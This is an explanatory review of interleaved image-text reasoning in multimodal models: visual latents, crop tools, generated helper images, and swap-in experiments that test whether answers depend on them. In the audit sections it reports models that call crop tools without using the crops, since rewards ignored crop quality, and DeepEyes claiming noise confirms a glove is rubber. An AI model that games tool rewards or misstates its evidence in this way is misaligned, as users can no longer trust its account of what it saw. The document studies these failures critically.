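# Interleaved image-text reasoning and visual latents in multimodal models

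## What does it mean to reason in text and images?

In interleaved image-text reasoning, an AI model works through a question about a picture by alternating written and visual steps before it answers. A visual step may be an image, such as a crop of the original picture or a drawing on top of it, or a short run of internal vectors, called visual latents, that people can't view directly. Most models that do this are vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. A few are unified multimodal models, which can generate images as well as read them.

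Since 2024, many groups have reported that such chains raise accuracy on puzzles, mazes and questions about small details, and several credit the gains to something like visual imagination. In 2026, other groups replaced the latents with noise or unrelated content and found that accuracy often barely changed. Understanding this dispute requires some knowledge of how these models process images.

### From a picture to words

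A language model works on a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. A picture has to become vectors too. *Latent Visual Reasoning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to do this. A vision encoder turns the picture, patch by patch, into vectors of visual features, and a small network called the projector maps them into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the resulting image tokens in one sequence with the tokens of the question.

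An image becomes many tokens. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes an open model family from Alibaba in which the projector merges each 2×2 block of features into one token. With 16-pixel patches, each token covers 32×32 pixels, so an 896×896 image becomes 28 × 28 = 784 tokens. The older Qwen2.5-VL has 14-pixel patches and uses 1,024 tokens for the same image, according to *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for reading long texts from images. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Error Yields to Scale* that a high-resolution image takes thousands of tokens, far more than the text of the question.

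Providers cap the number of tokens per image. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts one token for each 28 by 28 pixel square and allows up to 1,568 tokens per image, or 4,784 on its high-resolution tier. It shrinks images that exceed the limit. A photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels would need more than 15,000 tokens, so on the standard tier it shrinks to about a third of its width and height before the model receives it.

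The language model passes the whole sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector, called a hidden state, at every position, and each position can draw on all the positions before it, including image tokens. To produce the next token, the model uses the last layer's hidden state at the latest position to score every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. It turns that token back into a vector, appends it to the sequence and runs again. Each pick reduces a few thousand numbers to one token from a fixed vocabulary, which is a severe bottleneck if those numbers describe a shape.

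A chain of thought is whatever the model produces between the question and its final answer. The model reads its earlier steps when producing each new one, so later steps can use early intermediate results.

### One jigsaw question, four chains

BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception tasks, includes 150 jigsaw questions. In each one, the model gets two candidate pieces and a photo with its lower right corner missing, and must choose the piece that fits. One photo shows a group of people in suits. One candidate piece shows a dark suit with a notched lapel and a light blue tie, and the other shows pinstripes.

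A text-only chain describes the reasoning in words: the dark lapel at the edge of the photo continues into one piece, the pinstripes of the other would interrupt it, so the first piece fits. A reader can see every step and check it against the pictures. But the words leave out visual details that are hard to put into a sentence, such as the exact line of the lapel where the cut crosses it.

A second way is to let the model draw or crop. *Visual Sketchpad* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives OpenAI's GPT-4o image tools that it can use repeatedly. The model writes a plan, then writes Python code that crops, marks or overlays images, and receives the resulting picture as new input. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) describes o3, which could crop, zoom and rotate pictures within its chain of thought. For the suits puzzle, an obvious approach is to paste a candidate into the gap and look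 at the seam. The reader can see the plan, the code and the picture. Ordinary software makes the picture from the original pixels, so it shows the lapel as it appears in the original image.

A unified model can generate the helper image itself. In *ThinkMorph*, Gu, Hao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Bagel, an open unified model, on about 24,000 chains that run from text to image and back to text. On the suits question, their model first compares lapels and ties at length. It then emits a marker token that starts image generation and produces the photo with its corner filled in. Finally, it inspects the seam in text and gives the correct answer. Because the model generated the picture, nothing guarantees that the lapel in it matches the one in the candidate piece. In this chain, the model also names the right piece in its opening text and then generates a picture with that piece in place,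 so a reader can't tell whether the picture contributed to the answer.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Mental Imagery*, dropped the picture altogether. Their model, Mirage, writes text until it produces a special marker. It then skips the step that turns a hidden state into a word and feeds the hidden state itself back in as the next input. By default it does this four times before it returns to words. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, put both kinds of step into one formula, which comes apart into two cases:

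- text step: next input = E(Decode(h))
- latent step: next input = φ(h)

Here h is the last layer's hidden state, Decode picks a word, E looks up that word's vector, and φ is an optional projection. A latent step skips Decode, so it produces no word. In training, the model learns to make the four vectors approximate a compressed helper image (for the jigsaw, the photo with one candidate pasted into the gap), but in use there is no helper image. The reader sees only the text before and after the four vectors, each of which is a list of several thousand numbers.

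The vocabulary of imagination comes from psychology. Yang and colleagues cite Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler, who found in 1971 that people take longer to judge whether two drawings show the same solid object the further one drawing is turned from the other. They also cite Stephen Kosslyn, who argued that mental images are picture-like representations in the brain. This research is a good reason to try giving a model a sketch-like intermediate step, but it studied people, so it isn't evidence that four vectors inside a language model hold a sketch.

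The gains on the jigsaw questions are real but small. With the tools of *Visual Sketchpad*, GPT-4o went from 64.0 to 70.7 percent, or ten more correct answers out of 150. Gu and colleagues trained one version of Bagel to reason in text only and another to interleave text and images. The interleaved version scored 73.33 percent and the text-only version 68.67 percent, a difference of seven questions. A version that reasoned only in images scored 47.33 percent, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing. When they added some randomness to the sampling, the text-only and interleaved versions tied at 65.33 percent on a single attempt, but a gap reappeared with four or more attempts per question. Mirage reached 88 percent, against 87 for the same base model trained to answer directly. The cause of even a larger gain would be unclear, because the extra training, extra computing steps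 and visual content are introduced together.

### Encoded and used

Crediting a gain to visual imagination involves three claims. The first is that visual content forms in the added steps, so that the latents for the suits puzzle hold information about lapels. The second is that a person or a program can read this content out. A picture can simply be looked at, but reading a latent requires a tool, such as a second model that answers questions from the vectors alone. The third is that the answer depends on the content. Researchers say that content is encoded in a latent if it can be read out, and used if changing it changes the answer.

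Evidence for one of these claims is often used to support another. Yang and colleagues plotted Mirage's latents with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors near each other on a flat map, and found a compact cloud just outside the region of the image tokens and well away from the words. So the latents resemble image vectors in general. The plot doesn't establish that the latents for a given puzzle contain information about that puzzle, and we would also expect a compact cloud if the latents were much the same for every picture.

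Now suppose the latents do contain the relevant content. A photo of a harbour includes a small red boat, and the question asks for the boat's colour. The model produces four latents and answers "red". A researcher decodes the latents and also gets "red". When the researcher swaps in latents from another photo, one with a green boat, the model still answers "red". The original latents encoded the boat's colour, but the model didn't use them to answer the question.

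The model got the answer from the harbour photo, whose tokens were still in the sequence. This route from the original image to the answer, which skips the latents, is a bypass. A model can take it even when it is working normally. Mirage builds on Qwen2.5-VL, which represents an 896 by 896 pixel image with 1,024 tokens. With four latents added to the sequence, the position that produces the answer can draw on both the latents and the image tokens.

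Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, ran a test similar to the harbour experiment on real models. One was LanteRn, whose latents are trained to represent a crop of the input photo. The questions came from VisCoT, a dataset that marks the region of each photo that matters for the answer. The fully trained LanteRn answered 83 percent correctly with its own latents, 83 percent with oracle latents, which the researchers computed by compressing the correct crop, and 82 percent with latents from a crop of an unrelated image. Accuracy is an average, so it could hide answers that flipped in both directions. Still, if the model had depended on the latents, using ones from an unrelated image should have made many answers wrong.

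Such a test is an intervention. A researcher changes one part of the chain, keeps the question and the original image fixed, and lets the model finish. Observation alone can't show whether the latents influence the answer, because both derive from the same picture and will tend to agree whenever the model handles that picture well. Viveiros and colleagues use notation from the study of causation to write the changed run as P(y | do(z = z′), x), where x is the input, y the answer, z the latents and z′ their replacement. The "do" means that the researcher set the value of z instead of letting the model produce it. On the suits puzzle, z′ could be the latents from a different puzzle; in a chain with visible pictures, the researcher could swap in a composite with the pinstriped piece. If z′ contains no information about the right answer and the model still gives that answer, the original latents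 were not necessary for it. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because a poorly chosen z′ can disrupt the model. When Li, Chen and colleagues set Mirage's latents to values near zero, one version of the model began repeating itself and its accuracy collapsed. That breakdown is not evidence that the latents had held anything visual.

How completely the model can bypass a visual step depends on the step. For the 4,000-pixel photo that shrank to a third of its size on the way in, a tool that crops the original file and sends the crop as a new image adds detail that the first image tokens never contained. A latent that stands for a region of the picture as the model already received it adds no new information, and Viveiros and colleagues blame such latents for the bypass they found. The pasted jigsaw piece lies between these cases. It adds no pixels, but it puts two edges side by side that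 the model would otherwise have to compare across separate images.

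## When do drawn or cropped images improve a model's answers?

A helper image can come from software that the model calls or from an image generator. Software works from the original pixels, while a generator creates every pixel anew and may get details wrong. Software tools have raised accuracy on many tasks, but generated images have mostly lowered it, except in models trained for the task and on a few kinds of spatial question.

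### Drawing with code

Visual Sketchpad, the 2024 system that gave GPT-4o image tools, needs no training. Hu and colleagues describe the tools in the prompt, and the model decides when it has drawn enough to answer. For maths, the tools are plotting packages. For photos, they include specialist vision models that draw boxes around named objects, colour in segments or estimate depth. A search tool slides a window across the photo in 16 positions and returns the patches where a detector finds the object.

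Some of the largest gains came when drawing showed a structure that was only implicit in the input. Given a network as a table of numbers, GPT-4o found the maximum flow between two points in 25.0 percent of problems, and in 66.3 percent once it could draw the network. On geometry problems, where the usual drawing aid is an auxiliary line, its accuracy rose only from 62.5 to 66.7 percent, although it also received the code that plots the diagram. Drawing sometimes lowered accuracy, as when GPT-4 Turbo fell from 80.5 to 71.5 percent at judging whether a function is even, odd or neither. On V*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in high-resolution photos, GPT-4o reached 80.3 percent with the tools, 14.3 points more than without them.

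Part of the V* gain presumably comes from the detector that finds the object, and part of the 12.1-point gain on depth questions from the depth model. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a picture from the benefit of another model's abilities.

### Training a unified model to draw

A unified model can generate an image directly instead of writing code to produce it. It writes text one token at a time, but it typically makes an image by starting from random noise and refining the whole image over several dozen steps. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) describes a current open model of this type. The model puts text, finished images and the image being generated in one sequence. It uses everything earlier in the sequence to refine the unfinished image, but it can't use the unfinished image when processing the text and finished images.

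Such models get little practice at reasoning with their own images. In the main training stages of *SenseNova-U1.5*, sequences that alternate text and images make up 10 percent of the training mixture, and only about 8 percent of those sequences involve demanding multi-step reasoning. Most of the rest are tutorials, picture books, infographics and video. Later training rewards images for attractiveness, legible text and faithful edits, and none of these rewards depends on whether the image led to a correct answer.

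For ThinkMorph, Gu and colleagues built 24,990 training examples that combine step-by-step text with a helper image. The examples cover four kinds of task. For jigsaws, the image shows the reassembled pieces. For grid mazes, it shows a safe path in red, found by a search algorithm. For searches for an object in a photo, it shows a red box around the object, and for questions about bar charts, it highlights the relevant bars. GPT-4.1 wrote the text around the images. It was given the correct answer and told to hide that it had it.

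They then tuned Bagel, which has 7 billion parameters, in three modes: text only, images only, and interleaved. The image-only and interleaved versions learned from the same pictures. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Bagel before tuning | Text only | Images only | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSP (mazes) | 0.83 | 49.17 | 85.50 | 86.67 |
| VisPuzzle (jigsaws) | 35.00 | 63.50 | 61.25 | 73.75 |
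| V* (small objects) | 55.49 | 56.02 | 58.63 | 63.87 |
| ChartQA (bar charts) | 62.05 | 81.66 | 73.08 | 79.78 |
| MMVP (pairs of similar-looking images) | 70.33 | 76.33 | 73.00 | 82.66 |

On the mazes, adding text to the images raised the score by only 1.17 points. A path drawn in red across the maze already solves it, so the model only has to read off the moves. Bagel's score of 86.67 percent is therefore good evidence that it learned to draw paths, but weak evidence that alternating between words and pictures matters. Text-only tuning raised the score from 0.83 to 49.17 percent, more than half of the total gain.

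On the charts, text alone scored highest, by 1.88 points. A bar's label and value are easy to put into words, so highlighting the bar adds little. Interleaving text and images clearly beat either mode alone on the jigsaws, V*, and MMVP. Of the 191 questions in V*, the interleaved version answered 122 correctly, the image-only version 112, and the text-only version 107.

Gu and colleagues trained the text-only version on four times as many examples, but this didn't close the gap. It scored 47.17 percent on the mazes and 55.50 percent on V*, slightly less than before. The V* result starts from a low base, however. In their comparison, a ThinkMorph model trained on all four tasks scored 67.02 percent on V*, while Qwen2.5-VL, an ordinary vision-language model of the same size, scored 76.44 percent.

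### Are the new behaviours emergent?

Gu and colleagues also report three "emergent properties", behaviours they did not train for. One is that the model made kinds of edits absent from its tuning data. When asked whether a bell pepper is red or yellow, it generated an enlarged view of the pepper, although the only edits in its training chains for photos were red boxes. It also filled in missing regions and changed the viewpoint. Such edits made up as much as 10 percent of all visual operations on some benchmarks.

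They trace this skill to Bagel's pretraining, which included large amounts of mixed text and images. Certain phrases, such as "focus on", reliably trigger the zoom. So the tuning taught the model to use an existing skill inside a chain of reasoning, which is useful transfer but a weaker result than emergence. To show that the new edits help, they give worked examples that ended in correct answers, but they don't compare accuracy with and without the edits. A generated zoom also can't add detail the way a crop from the original file can, because the model draws the enlarged pepper from information it already has.

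The next property is "autonomous mode switching". Every training chain contained a picture, yet the model answered in text alone in 5.3 percent of cases. It got 81.25 percent of those questions right, against 73.96 percent when it had to draw. These percentages would be consistent with 78 and 71 correct answers out of 96, so the advantage may be as few as seven answers. Gu and colleagues also write that the forced runs gave "the same answers" but used about 75 percent more tokens, which is inconsistent with the difference in accuracy. They interpret the switch as a response to difficulty, in which the model skips the picture when text is enough. But Bagel could answer in text before the tuning, and occasionally reverting to that behavior would look much the same.

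They trained a further model on a mix of text-only, image-only and interleaved chains and sampled eight answers per question. On questions where the model drew in some answers but not others, the answers without pictures scored 9.75 points higher on MMVP and 1.84 higher on V*, but 2.98 lower on the BLINK jigsaws.

The paper's last claim is that interleaved reasoning benefits more from repeated attempts because its chains are more varied. The results support this only on the BLINK jigsaws, where going from one to eight attempts per question raised the interleaved version's score by 8.0 points and the text-only version's by 2.7. The text-only version gained more on the other three benchmarks (8.2 points against 5.2 on the mazes, 2.1 against 1.0 on V*, and 5.7 against 0.7 on MMVP), although the interleaved version scored higher on all three throughout. On the BLINK jigsaws, four interleaved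 attempts also used more tokens (4,269) than eight text-only attempts (2,879), although the paper presents the interleaved option as the more efficient one.

### Drawing without special training

ThinkMorph was trained on correct images for tasks similar to several of those it was tested on. Most models that can call an image generator have had no such training, and they do worse.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniG2U-Bench*, collected 3,000 questions that a drawing might help answer, from geometry and physics to puzzles and optical illusions, and tested more than 30 models on them. They report overall scores for seven unified models both when answering directly and when generating an image first. Six did worse after drawing, while the seventh, Bagel, rose from 35.84 to 36.10 percent. Ovis-U1 fell the most, from 32.15 to 24.19 percent overall and from 90 to 32 percent on chart questions.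 GPT-4o scored 35.44 percent with OpenAI's image generator and 38.96 percent on its own.

*Can Image Generation Help Visual Reasoning?* (Yu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) looks for the step that goes wrong when models reason with generated images. A vision-language model first writes a one- or two-sentence hint describing a useful helper image, such as a zoom into one panel of a chart. A generator draws the image, and the model answers with the original images, the hint and the helper image in context. Across 13 pairs of model and generator and ten tasks, accuracy fell in 106 of 130 cases, by 3.7 points on average. Gemini 3.0 Flash lost the most, 6.9 points on average, even though it had the best text-only score on eight of the ten tasks.

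Scores fell most on V*, dropping for every pair and by 21.0 points on average. In one example, the question is about a small blue stool, but the generated image shows a large white one. To isolate the picture's effect, Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-VL 8B answer the 191 questions under three conditions, with the same hint in context each time. It scored 60.21 percent with no added image, 58.64 percent with a second copy of the original photo, and 49.74 percent with a helper image generated by FLUX.1-Kontext. Compared with no added image, the generated helper turned 28 right answers into wrong ones and corrected eight, a net loss of 10.47 points (95 percent confidence interval: 4.71 to 16.75). A copy of the original lowered the score by only 1.57 points, so the mere presence of another image explains little of the loss.

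The same model scores 81.6 percent on V* when it answers directly, so planning an image may reduce accuracy even more than looking at one does. This comparison is rough because scores varied with the settings. Qwen3-VL 8B with the same generator scored 69.6 percent in the main experiment.

Using a real crop avoided the damage caused by a generated image, but barely improved on the hint alone. On 43 of the V* questions, the hint called for a crop or zoom. Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-VL choose the region and then cut it from the original pixels. The model got 31 of the 43 right with the real crop, 22 with a generated version, and 30 with the hint alone.

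Qwen3-VL benefited much less from cropping than GPT-4o, which gained 14.3 points on V* with Visual Sketchpad's tools. This may be because Visual Sketchpad used a separate detector to find the object, whereas Qwen3-VL had to find it unaided and could crop the wrong part of the image. The models may also have lost different amounts of detail when they first processed the image, which affects how much cropping helps.

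Yu and colleagues also tested Bagel without any tuning. It scored 67.0 percent on V* when it answered directly and 47.6 percent after drawing. The direct score is higher than the 63.87 percent that ThinkMorph reached with interleaved chains. Gu and colleagues' baseline of 55.49 percent comes from Bagel writing out its reasoning before answering. The two teams' prompts differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but part of ThinkMorph's gain on V* may be accuracy that Bagel had lost by reasoning in text.

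### Correct pictures that models can't use

Bad images were a common cause of failure on V* and chart questions, but they are not the whole problem. When Yu and colleagues replaced the generated helper image with a correct reference image, Qwen3-VL 8B gained only 2.5 points on jigsaws, 5.1 on mazes and 2.1 on multi-step questions.

*When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Zhu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) studies this question with six kinds of planning puzzle, including mazes, the box-pushing game Sokoban and a parking puzzle. Each kind has 100 puzzles at three levels of difficulty. The model must produce a complete list of moves, which a solver checks, so it can't score by guessing between options. In one condition the model receives a correct helper image, which shows the same puzzle with a grid and coordinates drawn over it.

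Strong proprietary models gained a great deal from the grid. Qwen3.6-Plus solved none of the hard mazes when reasoning in text, but 98 percent with the grid. GPT-5.4 rose from 2 to 58 percent on hard Sokoban, though its score on hard mazes barely changed, from 74 percent to 72. Open unified models mostly still scored very low. Seven of the eight solved at most 15 percent of even the easy mazes when given the correct grid, and Bagel solved none of the medium ones.

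Zhu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is understanding pictures rather than making them. As further support, they report that the correct grid did better than the open model's own grid in only 12 of 48 comparisons. In many of these, though, both scores were zero, which shows that a correct picture didn't help but not that the model's own picture was good. These models seem to fail at using the picture and may fail at making it too.

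The finding that grids help less on harder puzzles needs a similar qualification, because it rests on tests with correct grids. Zhu and colleagues tested the models' own drawings only on the easy puzzles, since scores on the harder ones were so low. On the easy puzzles, Google's Nano Banana 2 improved with a grid it had drawn itself, from 35 to 55 percent on mazes and from 35 to 70 percent on a tile-matching game. Each easy set appears to hold 20 puzzles, so one puzzle changes the score by five percentage points.

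A wrong picture can hurt a model's answers more than a meaningless one. On the easy mazes, Qwen3.6-Plus solved 70 percent by reasoning in text. It solved 60 percent when given an image of pure noise in place of the grid, and 15 percent when given a picture of a different maze. It solved 83.3 percent with a grid drawn by Nano Banana 2 and 100 percent with the correct grid. Noise is easy to ignore, but a plausible picture of the wrong maze supplies false walls. The picture of the large white stool in the V* example is also plausible but wrong.

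The same experiments cast doubt on some reported gains from drawing step by step, where the model makes a move, generates the resulting position and continues from there. Researchers usually run exactly as many rounds as there are moves in the answer key's shortest solution, which gives the model the solution's length. When Zhu and colleagues removed this hint and asked the model to estimate how many moves remained, the unified model Show-o2 fell from 56.6 percent to zero on the easy parking puzzles, and LLaDA2.0-Uni from 40.0 percent to zero.

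The step count may also have contributed to the best results in *UniG2U-Bench*. Wen and colleagues report that drawing improved some models' accuracy on mazes and sliding puzzles, with Bagel rising from 2.1 to 28.1 percent on mazes. Their models also alternate pictures and decisions for as many steps as the puzzle requires, and Zhu and colleagues list *UniG2U-Bench* among the benchmarks whose protocol they followed. Nobody has rerun those mazes without the step count, so how much it contributed is unknown. Accuracy rose on mazes for four of the seven models and on sliding puzzles for three, in one case by a tenth of a point. On questions that require several steps of spatial reasoning, accuracy rose for six of the seven.

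### Which tasks gain

Drawing looks most promising when the question is about a scene that doesn't exist yet. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the only task with consistent gains was judging whether an object would fit in a given place. Accuracy rose for 12 of 13 pairs, by as much as 23.8 points. On questions from the same benchmark about how things are currently arranged, it fell for 12 of 13. One plausible explanation is that a drawing of the object in its proposed place shows the scene the fitting question is about, and there is no existing evidence for the drawing to distort. The one controlled check doesn't confirm this. When the hint was held fixed, the generated image raised the score on the fitting questions from 62 to 64 out of 105, a difference well within chance.

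By contrast, generated images can hurt performance on questions about small details in the original image, because the generator has to reproduce those details. Even when the hint explicitly asked the generator to preserve objects, text and positions, the generated image lowered the V* score by 9.95 points.

Accurate drawings aren't enough either if the model struggles with something else. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the generated pictures from 1 to 5 on how well they carried out the intended visual step. OpenAI's image generator scored 4.69 on geometry, but GPT-4o's accuracy on those questions was 27.00 percent both with and without the pictures. Most models drew relatively well on perception questions but gained little, since the original image already showed what they needed.

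The form of the picture also matters. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a coordinate grid let the model describe a layout and reason about it in words. Correct pictures of the position after every move, however, often lowered accuracy. GPT-5.4 solved 74 percent of the hard mazes in text and none with these step-by-step pictures. In that format the model commits to one move at a time, and an invalid move or a detour ends the attempt. This also helps explain why ThinkMorph is unusually strong on mazes. Its helper image shows the whole path at once, and its training covered exactly that kind of drawing.

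### Choosing when to draw

If drawing helps on some questions and hurts on others, a model could gain by choosing when to draw. When Yu and colleagues made the generator optional, Qwen3-VL used it on only 2 to 12 percent of questions and stayed within 0.7 points of its text-only accuracy. The model avoided the harm from drawing, but it didn't identify the questions where a picture would have helped enough to raise its score.

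Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Guides You How to Draw*, studied versions of Bagel that other teams had tuned to insert drawings into maths solutions. Each time a model started a drawing, they compared two continuations of the same reasoning chain, one with the picture and one without. For one of the models, MathCanvas, the picture turned a wrong answer right in 27.1 percent of cases and a right answer wrong in 25.5 percent, so the average benefit was close to zero.

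They then sampled 16 chains for each problem. In 40.5 percent of problems, the drawing helped in at least one chain and hurt in at least one other, and no problem had drawings that always hurt. They infer that a drawing's usefulness depends on the reasoning so far as well as the problem, so a rule such as "draw for geometry, not for charts" would miss much of the variation. Chance is another possible explanation, because if the drawings had no effect and the sampled text varied from run to run, drawing would also appear to help about as often as it hurt.

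Their method, AdaViG, gives some reason to think that the difference is real. It checks each drawing after five refinement steps, when the picture is still mostly noise, and measures where the emerging image takes its information from. One measure is the balance between the written reasoning and the input picture:

- generation intent = attention to the text ÷ (attention to the text + attention to the input image)

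Attention here means the weight that the new image's positions give to other positions in the sequence. A low value on the first measure suggests that the model has no clear written plan for the drawing. The second measure, visual fidelity, is the attention to the tokens that encode the input image for understanding, and a low value suggests that the drawing is drifting from the original diagram. AdaViG abandons the drawing and continues in text only if both values fall below set thresholds.

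Gao and colleagues report that this raised accuracy by up to 5.7 percent without further training and cut the computation used for images by 25.0 to 91.0 percent. They chose the thresholds on 304 problems from MathVision, a benchmark of maths questions with diagrams. The two models needed different thresholds, so a new model would need its own calibration on problems with known answers.

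## Does the answer depend on the images a model adds?

A model that zooms in on a photo and then answers correctly may not have used the crop. Researchers have mostly intervened on crops, because the software that returns a crop can just as easily return a different one.

### Swapping the crop

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) audited six open models that can crop and zoom. Four of them (DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner, Mini-o3 and Thyme) are versions of Qwen2.5-VL trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The other two are the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL.

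The audit starts from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each part of the chain to the parts it can influence. The parts are the photo, the question, the tool call that names a region, the crop that comes back, and the answer. The photo and question can influence the answer directly. The tool call can influence it through the crop, which is the purpose of the tool, or without the crop. For example, a model that has written that it will zoom in to confirm a glove is rubber may become surer of "rubber" whatever image it receives.

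Comparing accuracy with and without the tool mixes all of these together. On V*, the tool raised Qwen3-VL 8B from 84.2 to 91.1 percent and Mini-o3 from 82.3 to 87.8 percent. DeepEyes scored 83.3 percent both with and without it.

To isolate the crop, Wang and colleagues stop the chain just after a call and continue it in two ways. One continuation receives the real crop, and the other receives a crop of the same shape from a random place in the same photo. They then append the marker that opens an answer and read off the model's probabilities for the options:

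- gap = P(correct option) − P(likeliest wrong option)
- visual evidence gain = gap after the real crop − gap after the random crop

Both continuations contain the same call, so its direct influence cancels. The remaining difference estimates the indirect effect, the part of the call's influence that passes through the picture. The estimate is local because it measures the model's preference at that moment rather than the answer it would reach after more reasoning.

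DeepEyes gained almost as much from a random crop as from the real one. Its gap widened by an average of 0.412 after the real crop and 0.359 after the random one. The visual evidence gain was within 0.01 of zero for 81 percent of DeepEyes's calls, 56 percent of Qwen3-VL 8B's and 29 percent of Mini-o3's.

A value near zero can mean that the model didn't use the crop or didn't need it. In 64 percent of its calls, Qwen3-VL 8B already had a gap above 0.95 in favour of the correct option before it received the crop, so the crop could not add much. On its other calls the average gain was 0.55. Qwen3-VL 8B therefore requests many crops it doesn't need but relies on them when it is unsure. DeepEyes gained only 0.10 on calls where the gap was not already above 0.95.

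Wang and colleagues also sorted whole answers into four groups. These are percentages of all V* questions:

| Model | Crops helped | Crops helped, but the model cropped for too long | Crops not needed or no help | No crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 7.9 | 0.0 | 72.8 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 20.9 | 3.1 | 70.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 24.1 | 4.2 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| Mini-o3 | 45.0 | 9.9 | 34.6 | 10.5 |

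Among answers that used the tool, crops made no useful difference in about 90 percent for DeepEyes, 75 percent for Qwen3-VL 8B and 39 percent for Mini-o3. Wang and colleagues call this group "Calling Without Looking", a name that suits DeepEyes better than Qwen3-VL. The group also includes answers in which the crops did affect the model, but every crop pushed it towards a wrong option. There can't be many of these for Qwen3-VL 8B, which gets only about 9 percent of the questions wrong.

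They also report that the accuracy gain from tools comes mostly from answers in the "crops helped" group. For Qwen3-VL 8B, that group adds 7.6 points and the other groups subtract slightly, for a total gain of 6.9. This is partly true by construction, since an answer enters the group only if a crop moved the model towards the correct option. The group's size is more informative, since about a fifth of the model's answers account for the whole gain.

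### Bad crops all the way through

In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced every crop during the run, so the model could respond to the replacements. With random crops, DeepEyes scored 83.8 percent on V*, slightly more than with real ones, and Thyme's score fell by only one point. Mini-o3's score fell from 87.8 to 23.6 percent, and Qwen3-VL 8B's fell from 91.1 to 30.4.

Much of this fall came from models that responded to a bad crop by trying again. On a question about what a glove is made of, Mini-o3 received a random crop, wrote that it had missed the glove, and chose a new region. Models that kept retrying often reached the limit of 12 calls without answering, which counted as wrong. Mini-o3 did so on 85 percent of questions and Qwen3-VL 8B on 59 percent. When Wang and colleagues made the models answer at the limit, accuracy recovered to 73.0 percent for Qwen3-VL 8B but only to 36.6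 percent for Mini-o3.

Even the recovered score is 11 points lower than Qwen3-VL 8B's score without any tool. A series of irrelevant crops is worse than no crops, much as a picture of the wrong maze was worse than noise in the puzzle tests. DeepEyes responded differently to the glove question. Given a square of random noise, it wrote that the glove was "indeed" made of a flexible material like rubber.

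These results cover only open models and only cropping. The test of single crops needs the model's probabilities, which OpenAI doesn't expose for o3.

### Wrong pictures and wrong words

In an earlier study, *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared how much models depend on the pictures and on the text in their chains. They had GPT-4o insert mistakes into the text while keeping the crops. Separately, they kept the text and replaced each crop with one that barely overlapped the original. On V*, wrong text lowered DeepEyes's accuracy by 13.1 points and wrong crops lowered it by 1.1. For Pixel-Reasoner, the drops were 8.2 and 1.6 points. Neither drop from wrong crops was distinguishable from chance.

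The comparison is uneven because a mistaken sentence can point directly to a wrong answer, whereas a crop of the wrong place usually just lacks the right one. Keeping the text fixed also leaks information. If a model saw the real crop and wrote "the glove is blue", that sentence still carries the crop's content after the crop is removed. Wang and colleagues rejected this design for that reason and had their models write all later text after seeing the bad crop. On V* they still found almost no effect for DeepEyes and a drop of 2.1 points for Pixel-Reasoner, so the leak doesn't explain the result there. But Pixel-Reasoner fell by 15.1 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite, a benchmark of high-resolution real-world scenes, so it seems to depend on its crops for some kinds of question.

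Liu and colleagues also asked whether the crops could have supported the answers. They used GPT-4o as a judge for two scores:

- Relevance is the share of chains whose crops support the answer the model gave.
- Sufficiency is the share in which GPT-4o, shown only the crops, answers the question correctly.

On V*, DeepEyes scored 50.0 percent for relevance and 59.4 percent for sufficiency. Pixel-Reasoner scored 26.2 and 41.0 percent. Scores were much lower on questions about the relative position of two objects. DeepEyes's crops were relevant in only 10 percent of these questions, perhaps because a tight crop around one object leaves out the other.

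*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler check, asking GPT-4o whether each crop contained the object in the question. An answer passed if at least one of its crops did. Among correct answers on V*, 57 percent of DeepEyes's and 43 percent of Pixel-Reasoner's passed.

These checks are more useful when a crop fails than when it passes. If no crop contains the glove, a correct answer about its material must come from the original photo or a guess. If a crop does contain the glove, the model may still have ignored that crop.

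### Rewarding better crops

Both groups blame the rewards used in training. Developers rewarded correct answers and, often, tool use, but not the quality of the crop. A model could therefore earn the full reward by cropping any part of the photo and answering correctly from the original.

Liu and colleagues add a reward for crops that are small but sufficient to answer the question. During training, a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, tries to answer from the crops alone. If it succeeds, the reasoning chain earns a bonus, which is larger when its crops use fewer image tokens than the average for other attempts at the same question. Without the size term, the model learned to crop almost the whole photo, which is nearly always sufficient.

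Their model's sufficiency score on V* was 75.9 percent, against 41.0 for Pixel-Reasoner, the baseline whose training they followed. The model's dependence on the crops changed much less. Wrong crops now lowered accuracy by 3.7 points (seven of the 191 questions), while wrong text lowered it by 17.8. On HR-Bench, a benchmark of fine detail in 4K and 8K images, the average drop from wrong crops was still small enough that it could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also found no consistent link between their faithfulness scores and accuracy.

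Hou and colleagues trained their own model, CodeV, to crop images by writing Python code. They reward each tool step as well as the final answer. A judge model scores whether the picture that the code returned gives useful evidence. The judge is given only the question and the picture, because CodeV could otherwise learn to phrase its reasoning in ways that raise its score. The tool reward counts for less than the answer reward, so that good crops can't make up for wrong answers.

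CodeV's crops contained the object about 1.3 to 2 times as often as those of the other models that regularly use tools, and its accuracy on V* was 84.8 percent. Adding step rewards to the reward for correct answers raised its average on a set of perception benchmarks from 67.5 to 69.7 percent. CodeV therefore learned to crop the right region, but its reward did not depend on whether it used the crops to answer.

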